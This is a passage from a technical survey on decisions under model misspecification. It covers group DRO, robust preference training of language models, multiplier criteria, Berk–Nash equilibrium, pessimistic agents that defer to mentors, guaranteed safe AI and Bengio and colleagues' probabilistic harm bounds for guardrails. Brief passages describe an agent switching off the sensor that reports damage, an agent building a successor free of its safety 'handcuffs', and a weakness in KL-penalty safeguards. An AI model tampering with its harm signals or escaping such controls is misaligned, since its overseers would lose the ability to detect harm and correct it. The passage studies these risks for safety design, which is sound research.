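A divergence ball contains many implausible distributions, and in image or text problems the worst of them may not be useful to train against. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used prior knowledge to define a smaller set. They divided the training data into groups and allowed any mixture of those groups. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so its maximum is the loss of the worst group. Their method, group DRO, trains the network to minimize that loss.

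They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer:

- In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, the network has to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
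- In MultiNLI, the network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 examples combine such a word with a sentence that follows.

At first the method made little difference. Large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has little left to improve. On CelebA, both group DRO and standard training had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. Group DRO helped once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing its weights much more strongly or by ending training early. They also added a term proportional to 1/√(group size) to each group's loss, because small groups are easier to overfit.

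The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and, at each step, multiplies the weight by an exponential function of the group's current loss. This is the same kind of tilting as in the dual formula. The final comparison included a simpler method, which samples from all groups equally often. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| Data | Standard training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
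| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. On the two image datasets, sampling the groups equally achieved most of the improvement. In 2022 Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared several such methods and found that balancing the groups, by discarding or reweighting examples, generally worked about as well for the worst group as more complex methods. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the groups and giving the small ones enough weight, rather than from the worst-case objective.

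The shocks show a similar pattern. Suppose an engineer can tell which shocks came from the wide component and fits a single normal distribution to both groups with log loss. Group DRO gives a variance of 25, which fits the wide group best, and a probability of harm of 11.5%. Equal weighting gives a variance of 13 and a probability of 4.8%. Both methods overestimate the probability of harm, which is the safer error, and both depend on someone having recorded and labelled the wide shocks.

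### Robust preference training of language models

Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these choices to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before this training. Later users may have different preferences from the people who made the choices.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst DPO loss over a ball around the distribution of the training pairs. The KL version weights each pair in proportion to e^(loss/τ), so a smaller τ puts more weight on high-loss pairs. The Wasserstein version uses the link to regularization to add a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the data. For a simple class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters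 shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). Ordinary DPO has a guarantee of n^(−1/2), and they leave open whether the robust versions can match it.

Other researchers use different ambiguity sets. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to address changes in users' prompts. *TPO* (2026) proposes a three-level form of robust preference training for data that differs from the training data.

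Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it on simulated preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that shifted gradually towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the preferences matched those in training but got much worse as they shifted, while both robust versions remained stable.

They also trained Llama models of up to eight billion parameters on answers that a reward model had ranked. For the largest model they ran only the KL version, because of limited computing power. The scores on a set of standard benchmarks were:

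| Benchmark | DPO | KL version, τ = 0.005 | KL version, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

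The robust model followed instructions better and scored far higher in mathematics, but did clearly worse at multistep reasoning. These benchmarks measure skills, not whether the answers suit people with other preferences. Ordinary DPO's mathematics score of 0.03 is so low that the training may have damaged the model, in which case the robust version gained partly by doing less damage. The GPT-2 experiment tests a change of preferences more directly, but Xu and colleagues simulated the preferences and chose in advance the two emotions between which the preferences shifted.

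The KL version is also limited to reweighting the training pairs, because any KL ball around an empirical distribution contains only distributions over the observed data. It can give more weight to a preference that a few pairs express, but it cannot add one that no pair expresses.

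## Choosing actions and data with models known to be wrong

In distributionally robust optimization, a distribution just inside the ambiguity set counts in full and one just outside it does not count at all. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced this sharp edge with a gradual penalty, drawing on earlier work in control theory. Their multiplier criterion starts from a single model Q and gives each action a the value

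max over P of { E_P[loss(a, X)] − λ KL(P ‖ Q) }

The decision-maker then picks the action with the lowest value. P ranges over all distributions, but each one pays λ for every nat of its divergence from Q. A small λ makes large departures from the model cheap, which leads to more cautious choices. As λ grows, the value approaches the ordinary expected loss under Q. By the identity behind the dual formula for a KL ball, the maximum equals

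λ log E_Q[e^(loss(a, X)/λ)]

so the decision-maker can calculate it from Q alone.

### Ambiguity and misspecification

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, uses "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which of several models is right, and "misspecification" for the possibility that none of them is.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black justifies both choices, since the first implies that it is below one third and the second that it is above one third. The urn involves only ambiguity, because the bettor knows that one of 61 possible compositions is the true one.

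Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, proposed a criterion for people who have both worries. The journal version appeared in 2026. If M is the list of models, the value of an action is

V(a) = max over P of { E_P[loss(a, X)] − min over Q in M of c(P, Q) }

where c is a measure of distance that is zero only when P equals Q. (They use utilities instead of losses, which reverses the signs.) The listed models pay no penalty. Every other distribution pays according to its distance from the nearest listed model, so the unlisted distributions form a "protective belt" around the list.

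If c is λ times the KL divergence, the formula simplifies to

V(a) = max over Q in M of λ log E_Q[e^(loss(a, X)/λ)]

The decision-maker calculates the multiplier value for each listed model and takes the worst. The maximum over Q guards against ambiguity, and the penalised worst case around each Q guards against misspecification. If λ is infinite, the guard against misspecification disappears, and V(a) is the worst expected loss over the list. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a decision-maker with infinite λ misspecification neutral. They prove that, under their criterion, only a neutral decision-maker always prefers the action with the lower expected loss when all the listed models agree on which of two actions that is.

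### Approving or refusing the device

Suppose the regulator from the previous section lists two models of the shocks, N(0, 1) and N(0, 2.2). Approving the device leads to a loss of 1,000 if a shock exceeds 6, and refusing it leads to a loss of 1. The expected loss from approval is 0.000001 under the first model and 0.026 under the second. Both are below 1, so even a regulator who assumes the worse model approves the device.

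Adding a fear of misspecification can reverse the decision. The value of refusing stays at 1, because that loss is the same under every distribution, but the value of approving rises as λ falls:

| λ | Value of approving | Probability of harm under the worst P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.026 | 0.0026% | Approve |
| 500 | 0.083 | 0.019% | Approve |
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.39% | Approve |
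| 100 | 45 | 37% | Refuse |
| 50 | 472 | 99.99% | Refuse |

The regulator refuses this device when λ is below about 188 and approves it above that. Refusing is correct, since the true expected loss from approval is 5.8. For a device whose shocks all follow N(0, 1), a regulator who lists only that model approves at any λ above about 60. A λ between 60 and 188 therefore gives the right decision for both devices, but the regulator would have to know the true distributions to find this range. The value is also very sensitive to λ, rising about sixtyfold when λ falls from 200 to 100.

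Some mistakes remain at every λ. With a KL penalty, if all the listed models agree that one event is more probable than another, the decision-maker prefers to bet on the first. Suppose an engineer can protect the device against shocks between 5 and 5.5 or against shocks above 6, but not both, and either kind would do the same damage. The milder shocks are more probable under both models, and about ten times as probable under N(0, 2.2). The engineer therefore protects against the milder shocks, although shocks above 6 are actually five times as common.

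### The axioms

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from conditions on two rankings of the available actions. The mental preference contains only comparisons that the decision-maker could defend with arguments, so it may leave some pairs unranked. The behavioural preference ranks every pair, because the decision-maker eventually has to choose. The main axioms are:

- Consistency: the behavioural preference follows the mental preference wherever the latter ranks a pair.
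- Caution: the decision-maker takes a certain outcome over an uncertain action unless the mental preference ranks the action at least as high.
- Objective coherence: if two actions almost surely have the same consequences under every listed model, the decision-maker is indifferent between them.
- Subjective coherence: the decision-maker never chooses an action over a certain outcome that would be better if a listed model, or a mixture of listed models, were true. No other distribution has this status.

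These axioms, together with some technical conditions, hold exactly when the behavioural preference follows the criterion for some utility function and some distance c. The mental preference then ranks one action above another only if the first action's penalised value is at least as good for every listed model.

Objective coherence limits the protection the criterion offers. If every listed model assigns zero probability to a particular harm, the decision-maker is indifferent between an action that could cause it and an otherwise identical action that could not, however low λ is.

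The caution axiom is the reason for taking the worst case over the list of models. Formenti describes a version without this axiom, in which the decision-maker still calculates a penalised value for each model but may combine the values in other ways, such as averaging them. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses a related criterion to choose estimators, judging each by its worst expected loss over distributions that satisfy known constraints, again with a KL penalty for distance from a baseline model.

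### A posterior with a margin for misspecification

The criteria above treat the list as given and do not use data to favour some models over others. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, combine a Bayesian posterior with separate precautions against ambiguity and misspecification. The steps are:

1. Choose a statistic that summarises a known distribution of losses. It could be the mean, or the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst few per cent of losses and the standard measure of market risk in banking.
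2. Compute the posterior, then consider other ways of weighting the candidates. In the simplest version, the new weights may multiply the posterior probability of any group of candidates by at most 1/(1 − β). Each set of weights gives an averaged prediction, and these predictions form an ambiguity set.
3. Put a KL ball of radius ε around every distribution in the set, and take the highest value of the statistic over all the balls.

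The parameter β represents aversion to ambiguity, and ε represents fear of misspecification. Suppose an analyst with a uniform prior on the probability of harm has seen 50 harmless shocks. Averaging over the posterior gives a predicted probability of harm of 1.9%. If β is 0.6, the analyst can shift all the weight to the most pessimistic 40% of the posterior, which raises the highest prediction to 3.7%. This increase shrinks as the posterior narrows, but the margin ε remains.

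The long-run guarantee concerns independent observations from a true distribution P* that is not among the candidates. Assume that one candidate, θ*, is closest to P* and that the posterior concentrates on it. For any bounded loss, the final value then converges to the highest value of the statistic in the KL ball around θ*. If

ε ≥ KL(P* ‖ θ*)

the ball contains P*, so the limit is at least the true value of the statistic. The proof also requires the candidates to vary continuously with their parameters and the statistic to vary continuously with the distribution of losses. The mean and the expected shortfall satisfy the second requirement, but a quantile may not. The guarantee is about the limit, so the value can still be too low in a finite sample.

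In the shock example, the posterior over normal distributions with mean 0 concentrates on N(0, 2.2), so the estimated probability of harm converges to the previous section's bound for a KL ball around that distribution. The condition holds if the margin ε is at least 0.22, although a value just above 0.025 is enough for this harm. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how wrong the model is, because we cannot confirm from the data alone that the margin is large enough.

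The Bayesian method of Shapiro and colleagues, which averages the worst cases around the candidate models, has a similar long-run guarantee. But Van Oosten and Wang prove that it can estimate a lower risk when the analyst is less certain. Suppose the posterior is evenly divided between N(0, 1) and N(0, 2.2), and ε is 0.22. Averaging the two worst cases gives a 2.5% probability of harm, whereas an analyst who was certain of the averaged prediction would get 3.2%. Van Oosten and Wang's method gives 3.2% if β is 0 and 3.5% if β is at least 0.5. They warn that a bank could similarly lower its capital requirement by averaging the expected shortfall over widely spread beliefs.

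### Learners whose actions determine their data

The learner has so far received the same data whatever they did. When actions affect the data, they also affect which candidate fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend Berk's result to this case. The journal version appeared in 2016. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the learner takes action a. The closest candidates are now those that minimise

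Σ σ(a) KL(P*(· | a) ‖ P_θ(· | a))

where P*(· | a) is the true distribution of outcomes after action a, and P_θ(· | a) is the candidate's prediction. A pattern of behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action in it is optimal given the learner's beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability only to the closest candidates. In a game with several players, the true distribution also depends on what the others do.

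Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. It need not settle down, and some equilibria may be unreachable from any reasonable prior. Actions that the learner never takes have no weight in the sum, so the data place no limit on beliefs about them. A learner who wrongly considers an action dangerous may never find out, while one who wrongly considers it safe may find out by causing harm. (Later proposals have an AI agent defer to a mentor when it is unsure.)

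One of their examples formalises a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A student performs twice, and an instructor offers praise or criticism in between. The two performances are independent draws from N(0, 1), so the feedback has no effect. The instructor believes that

second performance = first performance + effect of the feedback + noise

This leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. She wants the second performance to be good, but also dislikes insincerity. Suppose she incurs a loss of 2|s| when she criticises an above-average performance s or praises a below-average one.

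If she starts out sincere, the performances she criticises average −0.80 and the ones that follow average 0. She concludes that criticism adds 0.80 and, by the same reasoning, that praise subtracts 0.80. Criticism then seems to be worth 1.6 more than praise, which outweighs the loss from insincerity for any performance below 0.8. She therefore begins to criticise moderately good performances, which changes her data and her estimates again. The process settles at a cutoff of 0.88, where she praises only the best 19% of performances and believes that criticism adds 0.33 and praise subtracts 1.43. Her insincere criticism reduces her payoff by an average of 0.26 per student without improving later performances.

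Observing more students will not correct her belief, because performances do improve by an average of 0.33 after criticism and fall by 1.43 after praise, as she expects. If her model had multiplied the first performance by an unknown coefficient, she would have learned that the coefficient was zero and that her feedback had no effect.

A wrong model can also lead to the right action. In another of their examples, a taxpayer faces a progressive tax but believes the marginal rate is the same at every income. If she fits a straight line with an intercept to her tax bills, she correctly estimates the expected marginal rate at the effort she chooses, and that effort is optimal. If she assumes tax is proportional to income, she mistakes the average rate for the higher marginal rate and works too much.

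Unlike the learners in these examples, the players Formenti studies doubt their models. They play games in which each receives limited feedback about the others. More informative feedback narrows the set of possible steady states, but greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect. An ordinary Nash equilibrium in which players randomise may no longer be a steady state, because players who fear that their correct beliefs are wrong may prefer other actions.

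### Queries that amplify a model's error

In active learning, a learner chooses queries to learn as much as possible from few observations. The standard Bayesian method picks the query expected to be most informative about the model's parameters. A wrong model can therefore harm both the choice of data and their interpretation.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, test this on the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus noise. The learner fits a straight line to predict y for inputs spread evenly between −4 and 4. The most informative queries for a straight line are at the two ends. With many queries there, the fitted line predicts −7 at x = 0, where the curve equals 1. Its mean squared error over the whole range is 34.1, compared with 5.7 for the best possible line, which the learner would eventually find with random queries.

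Let f* be the true curve, f̄ the best candidate and f̂ the fitted one. Tang and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The averages are over the inputs for which the learner will need predictions. The first part is the model's own error, which no choice of queries can reduce. The second is the error in fitting the model. The third, error amplification, is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to offset each other. For the line fitted at the ends, the three parts are 5.7, 28.4 and 0.

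They also prove an upper bound on the total error. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio between how common an input is in use and how common it is among the queries. If that ratio is ten, the bound is ten times as high as it would be with representative queries.

Their remedy, R-IDeA, scores each possible query by multiplying three factors. The first is the information expected from the query. The second is higher for queries that make the sample more representative of the inputs on which the model will be used. The third is higher where the fitted model differs strongly from a second model, trained on the same data, that stands in for the best candidate. New data at such points should reduce fitting errors that add to the model's own error.

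The reasoning behind the third factor has a gap. Tang and colleagues state a theorem that the two errors have the same sign whenever f̂ and f̄ differ by enough. But a large difference can be in either direction. If the truth is 0, the best candidate predicts 1, and the fitted model predicts −5, then the difference is large but the errors have opposite signs.

R-IDeA nevertheless worked well in the experiment with the curve, where it had the lowest average error over 20 runs after ten queries. A version without the third factor had the next lowest and also beat random queries, while the standard method did worse than random. When Tang and colleagues made the line a poorer model by adding a cubic term to the curve, R-IDeA's advantage over random queries shrank but did not disappear. When the model was correct, all the methods had similar errors. Reduced amplification cannot explain R-IDeA's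 advantage here, because the third part of the error is always zero when every straight line is a candidate. The third factor must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the queries were spread out.

In another experiment, the learner had to locate two sources of a signal from 30 measurements. In a third, it had to choose how long after a drug dose to take one blood sample from each of ten patients in turn. With well-chosen settings, R-IDeA again had the lowest error in both experiments, even though its queries were the least representative. With other settings, it did worse than random queries in both. Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the settings. A learner could compare them on a random sample of inputs, but that sample would use up some of the observations that active learning is meant to save.

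## World models with a bound on the probability of harm, from 2020

A learner that finds out which actions are dangerous by trying them may do irreversible harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids this by planning for the worst of its plausible world models and sometimes letting a trusted mentor act in its place. The paper's results assume realizability, as does most later work on bounding harm.

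### Planning for the worst plausible model

The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. At each step, it ranks its candidate world models by posterior probability and selects from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. For every plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models. It then follows the plan for which this value is highest.

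Suppose a familiar plan has an expected reward of 0.6 under every model. A novel plan has an expected reward of 0.9 under a model with 90% of the posterior and zero under a second model with 8%. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models and prefers the novel plan, whose average reward is at least 0.81. The pessimistic agent with β at 95% has to keep both models, so it values the novel plan at zero and chooses the familiar one.

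Such an agent rarely explores, and might never learn strategies that the mentor already knows. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a rule for when to ask the mentor to act. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, then calculates the reward the modeled mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

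Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. Besides realizability, they assume that the mentor's policy is among the candidates the agent considers for it, and that the real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. The results describe the limit and give no estimate of how quickly the agent approaches it.

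### Respecting precedent

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The agent's list must contain every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to recognise E within slightly tighter limits. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor is choosing the action, is then at least

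1 − (1 − β)/(c w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and c is the prior probability of a modified environment divided by w. The modified environment is identical to the true one until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. If its prior probability is a thousandth of w, c is 0.001.

Until E happens, the two environments make the same predictions, so the modified one's posterior probability stays at c times that of the true one. The true environment's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, for a reason that the harm bound below also relies on. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the modified environment among its models. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or hands over to the mentor.

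Nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognise it afterwards. If E is a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause, the agent probably won't cause it either. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone before the agent takes over would raise the probability of the true environment, but c would stay the same until E happens.

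The agent can earn more than the mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism. However, the theorem applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones, and the agent can be computed in practice only when its list of models is very simple.

### Golden handcuffs

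Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst case with an ordinary average over the models. The true rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent used to good rewards then has little to gain from something new and a great deal to lose. If it gives a probability p to receiving −L forever, the value of its best plan is at most

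1 − (L + 1)p

The mentor takes over whenever this value is −1 or lower, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the mentor take over.

The prior is a mixture of all environments that a program can simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. It includes environments in which a given event triggers the disaster, and these have more weight if the event is easy to describe. Suppose the shortest program that recognises the event is K bits long. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), for some constant C, the agent is never the first to cause the event. Each additional bit of description doubles the required L, and their upper bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L.

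The mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. This gives a rate of learning, which the 2020 agent lacked. The new agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. Proving this requires the true environment to be in the mixture, but proving the safety result doesn't. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent exactly and that it can't tell good novelty from bad. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

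Other researchers have used trusted policies in different ways. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can achieve high reward even when some mistakes are permanent, though the result relies on a measure of how similar two situations are. Developers of language models commonly penalise a model for KL divergence from a base policy. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in this safeguard when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor.

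### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking a system's behaviour separately, however its developers built it, rather than relying on the system to plan cautiously, as the agents above must. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

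For a machine that synthesises DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the machine to refuse sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins. Without a world model, a verifier could only check how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what effects those outputs have.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

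| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
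| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so it meets the framework's requirement that a world model overestimate effects where feasible. If nothing the abstraction allows is harmful, nothing the real system does is harmful either. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities and verifying safety for each one. A model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to a certain speed. Raising that speed makes the proof safer to rely on but harder to obtain, and if the assumed speed is high enough, the car can't drive anywhere near people.

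One objection to the framework is that the world may be too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, since a model can predict whether a plan will succeed and still be wrong about its side effects. They also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

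They want the guarantee to reflect doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe under it should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Somebody still has to justify the choice of ε. Monitors could look for signs that the model is wrong while the system is running and switch to a backup rather than shutting the system down, which would be dangerous if it were controlling a moving car.

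### A cautious candidate for independent data

Engineers can deliberately make a hand-written world model pessimistic, but a model learned from data needs another source of caution. Bengio and colleagues try to get this caution from the posterior over theories. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member foresees, whereas the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is always at least as high as the correct member's prediction.

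In practice some candidate theories are more plausible than others. For a proposed action, let hᵢ be the probability of harm according to candidate i, and pᵢ its posterior probability. The true candidate's values are h* and p*. The cautious candidate is the one with the highest product pᵢhᵢ, and its values are h̃ and p̃.

If the observations are independent draws from the true distribution, the posterior probability of the true candidate converges to 1. This requires a countable list of distinct candidates and a positive prior on the true one. From some point on, the true candidate therefore has the highest posterior, and

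p* h̃ ≥ p̃ h̃ ≥ p* h*

The first inequality holds because p* is the highest posterior, and the second because the cautious candidate has the highest product. Dividing by p* gives h̃ ≥ h*, so the cautious candidate does not understate the probability of harm. The same point in the data works for every proposed action, but the theorem gives no way to tell when the data have reached it.

Suppose the candidates for the shocks are N(0, 1), N(0, 25) and the true 95:5 mixture, with equal priors. After 50 shocks that all happen to be ordinary, N(0, 1) typically has about 80% of the posterior and the mixture about 20%. Averaging over the candidates gives a 0.12% probability of a shock above 6, a fifth of the true 0.58%. The mixture is the cautious candidate, because 20% of its 0.58% is far more than 80% of the one in a billion under N(0, 1), and it gives the correct probability. The bound happens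 to hold here even though the true candidate doesn't yet have the highest posterior.

### A bound for data of any kind

An AI agent's observations aren't independent, because its earlier observations influence what it does next, so the true candidate's posterior may never approach 1. For example, two candidates could make the same predictions for every action the agent has tried but different predictions for one it has never taken. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that doesn't require the posterior to converge.

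Write p_t for the posterior probability of the true candidate after t observations, and p₀ for its prior. Let P*(z) be the probability that the true candidate gives to the next observation z in light of the earlier ones, and m(z) the averaged prediction of all the candidates. By Bayes' rule,

1/p_{t+1} = (1/p_t) · m(z)/P*(z)

Since z really does come from P*, the expected value of the right side is

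Σ P*(z) · (1/p_t) · m(z)/P*(z) = (1/p_t) Σ m(z) ≤ 1/p_t

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under P*. P*(z) cancels, and the probabilities m(z) add up to at most 1. So 1/p_t is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one.

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose expected price never rises. If the price had more than a 5% chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could buy the share, sell it if that happened, and make money on average. Applied to 1/p_t, the inequality means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

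p_t ≥ δ p₀ at every time t

For example, if the true candidate's prior is 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%. No tighter bound holds in general. Suppose the first observation has probability δ under the true candidate and probability 1 under its only rival, and both assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. The true candidate's odds are then multiplied by δ and stay at that level.

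The next step is to choose which candidates to take seriously. List them in order of posterior probability, highest first, and pick a cut-off α between 0 and 1. The n-th candidate is plausible if

its posterior ≥ α × (total posterior of the first n)

The plausible set always contains the leading candidate and is finite even if the full list is infinite. This is because each further plausible candidate multiplies the running total of posterior probability by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If α is 0.01 and the leading candidate has 10% of the posterior, the set has at most 230 members.

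Now choose α below δp₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true candidate's posterior always stays above α. It then always meets the condition for being plausible, since the total on the right side is at most 1. The highest probability of harm in the set can't be lower than that of one of its members, so

h* ≤ max of hᵢ over the plausible set

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all times and all proposed actions at once. If the true distribution is not on the list, the set cannot contain it.

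Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't need the set. It is the highest product pᵢhᵢ divided by δp₀. With a prior of 1% and a δ of 5%, the bound is 2,000 times that product, so it often exceeds 1 and places no limit on the probability of harm.

### How much caution the bound requires

With three equally likely candidates for the shocks and a δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.0167. With α at 0.016, all three candidates are plausible before any data arrive, and the bound on the probability of harm is 11.5%, the probability under N(0, 25). About four ordinary shocks are usually enough to remove N(0, 25). The bound then falls to 0.58%, the probability under the mixture, which is also the true probability. It stays there if the next 46 shocks are ordinary too.

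A longer list needs a much lower cut-off. With a thousand equally likely candidates, α must be below 0.00005. If candidates are programs whose prior halves with each bit, a true program of 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a rival drops out only after it falls about 72 nats behind the leading candidate. A rival that matches the true candidate on everything observed so far, but predicts harm from an untried action, may never drop out. The user also has to choose α without knowing the true candidate's prior.

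Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work.

### Harm that goes unrecorded

The data may also record harm incorrectly. Suppose an agent can switch off the sensor that reports damage. The true candidate defines harm as damage that has occurred. A rival candidate makes the same predictions but defines harm as damage that the sensor has reported.

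As long as the sensor works, the two candidates assign the same probability to all the data, so the odds between them don't change. If the sensor fails, the records follow the rival candidate's predictions, and the true candidate loses probability on average. More data therefore can't be expected to favour the correct meaning of harm, even if every record so far is accurate.

However, if α is low enough, both candidates are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If the true candidate counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the bound can flag the first attempt before it happens. The argument does not apply after the first successful attempt.

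### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game with ten actions, or arms. Each arm has ten visible features, all either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's mean reward is the number of those features that equal 1. The actual reward adds normal noise with variance 1. The prior gives equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists, so realizability holds by design.

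The game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold of about 4.1, the average mean reward of the best arm. Pulling an arm with a mean reward of 4 therefore causes an explosion about 45% of the time, and pulling one with a mean of 2 does so about 2% of the time. The most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous, much as profits can conflict with safety. The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

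A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit C. If it blocks all ten, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the probability over 10,000 episodes:

- the cautious candidate from the bound for independent data, although the data here are not independent
- the highest probability in the plausible set
- the average over the posterior
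- the true probability, which a real guardrail would not know

The guardrail that used the true world model allowed almost no deaths when the limit C was low, but many when C was 0.1, probably because small risks add up. At that limit it can still permit arms with a mean of 2, and using one for 25 steps gives about a 35% chance of an explosion. The guardrail that averaged over the posterior also prevented deaths at low limits, but at higher ones it led to frequent deaths and generally less reward than the guardrail with the true model.

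The results for the plausible set depended strongly on the cut-off. With α close to 1, the set contained little more than the leading candidate, so the guardrail seldom blocked anything and the agent often died. The added risk increased reward up to a point, but at a C of 0.1 early deaths eventually reduced it. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, which kept both deaths and rewards low. The cautious candidate was similarly strict. At intermediate cut-offs, the plausible set did about as well as the average over the posterior, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The results therefore don't show that a guardrail with the guarantee balances safety and reward better than averaging does.

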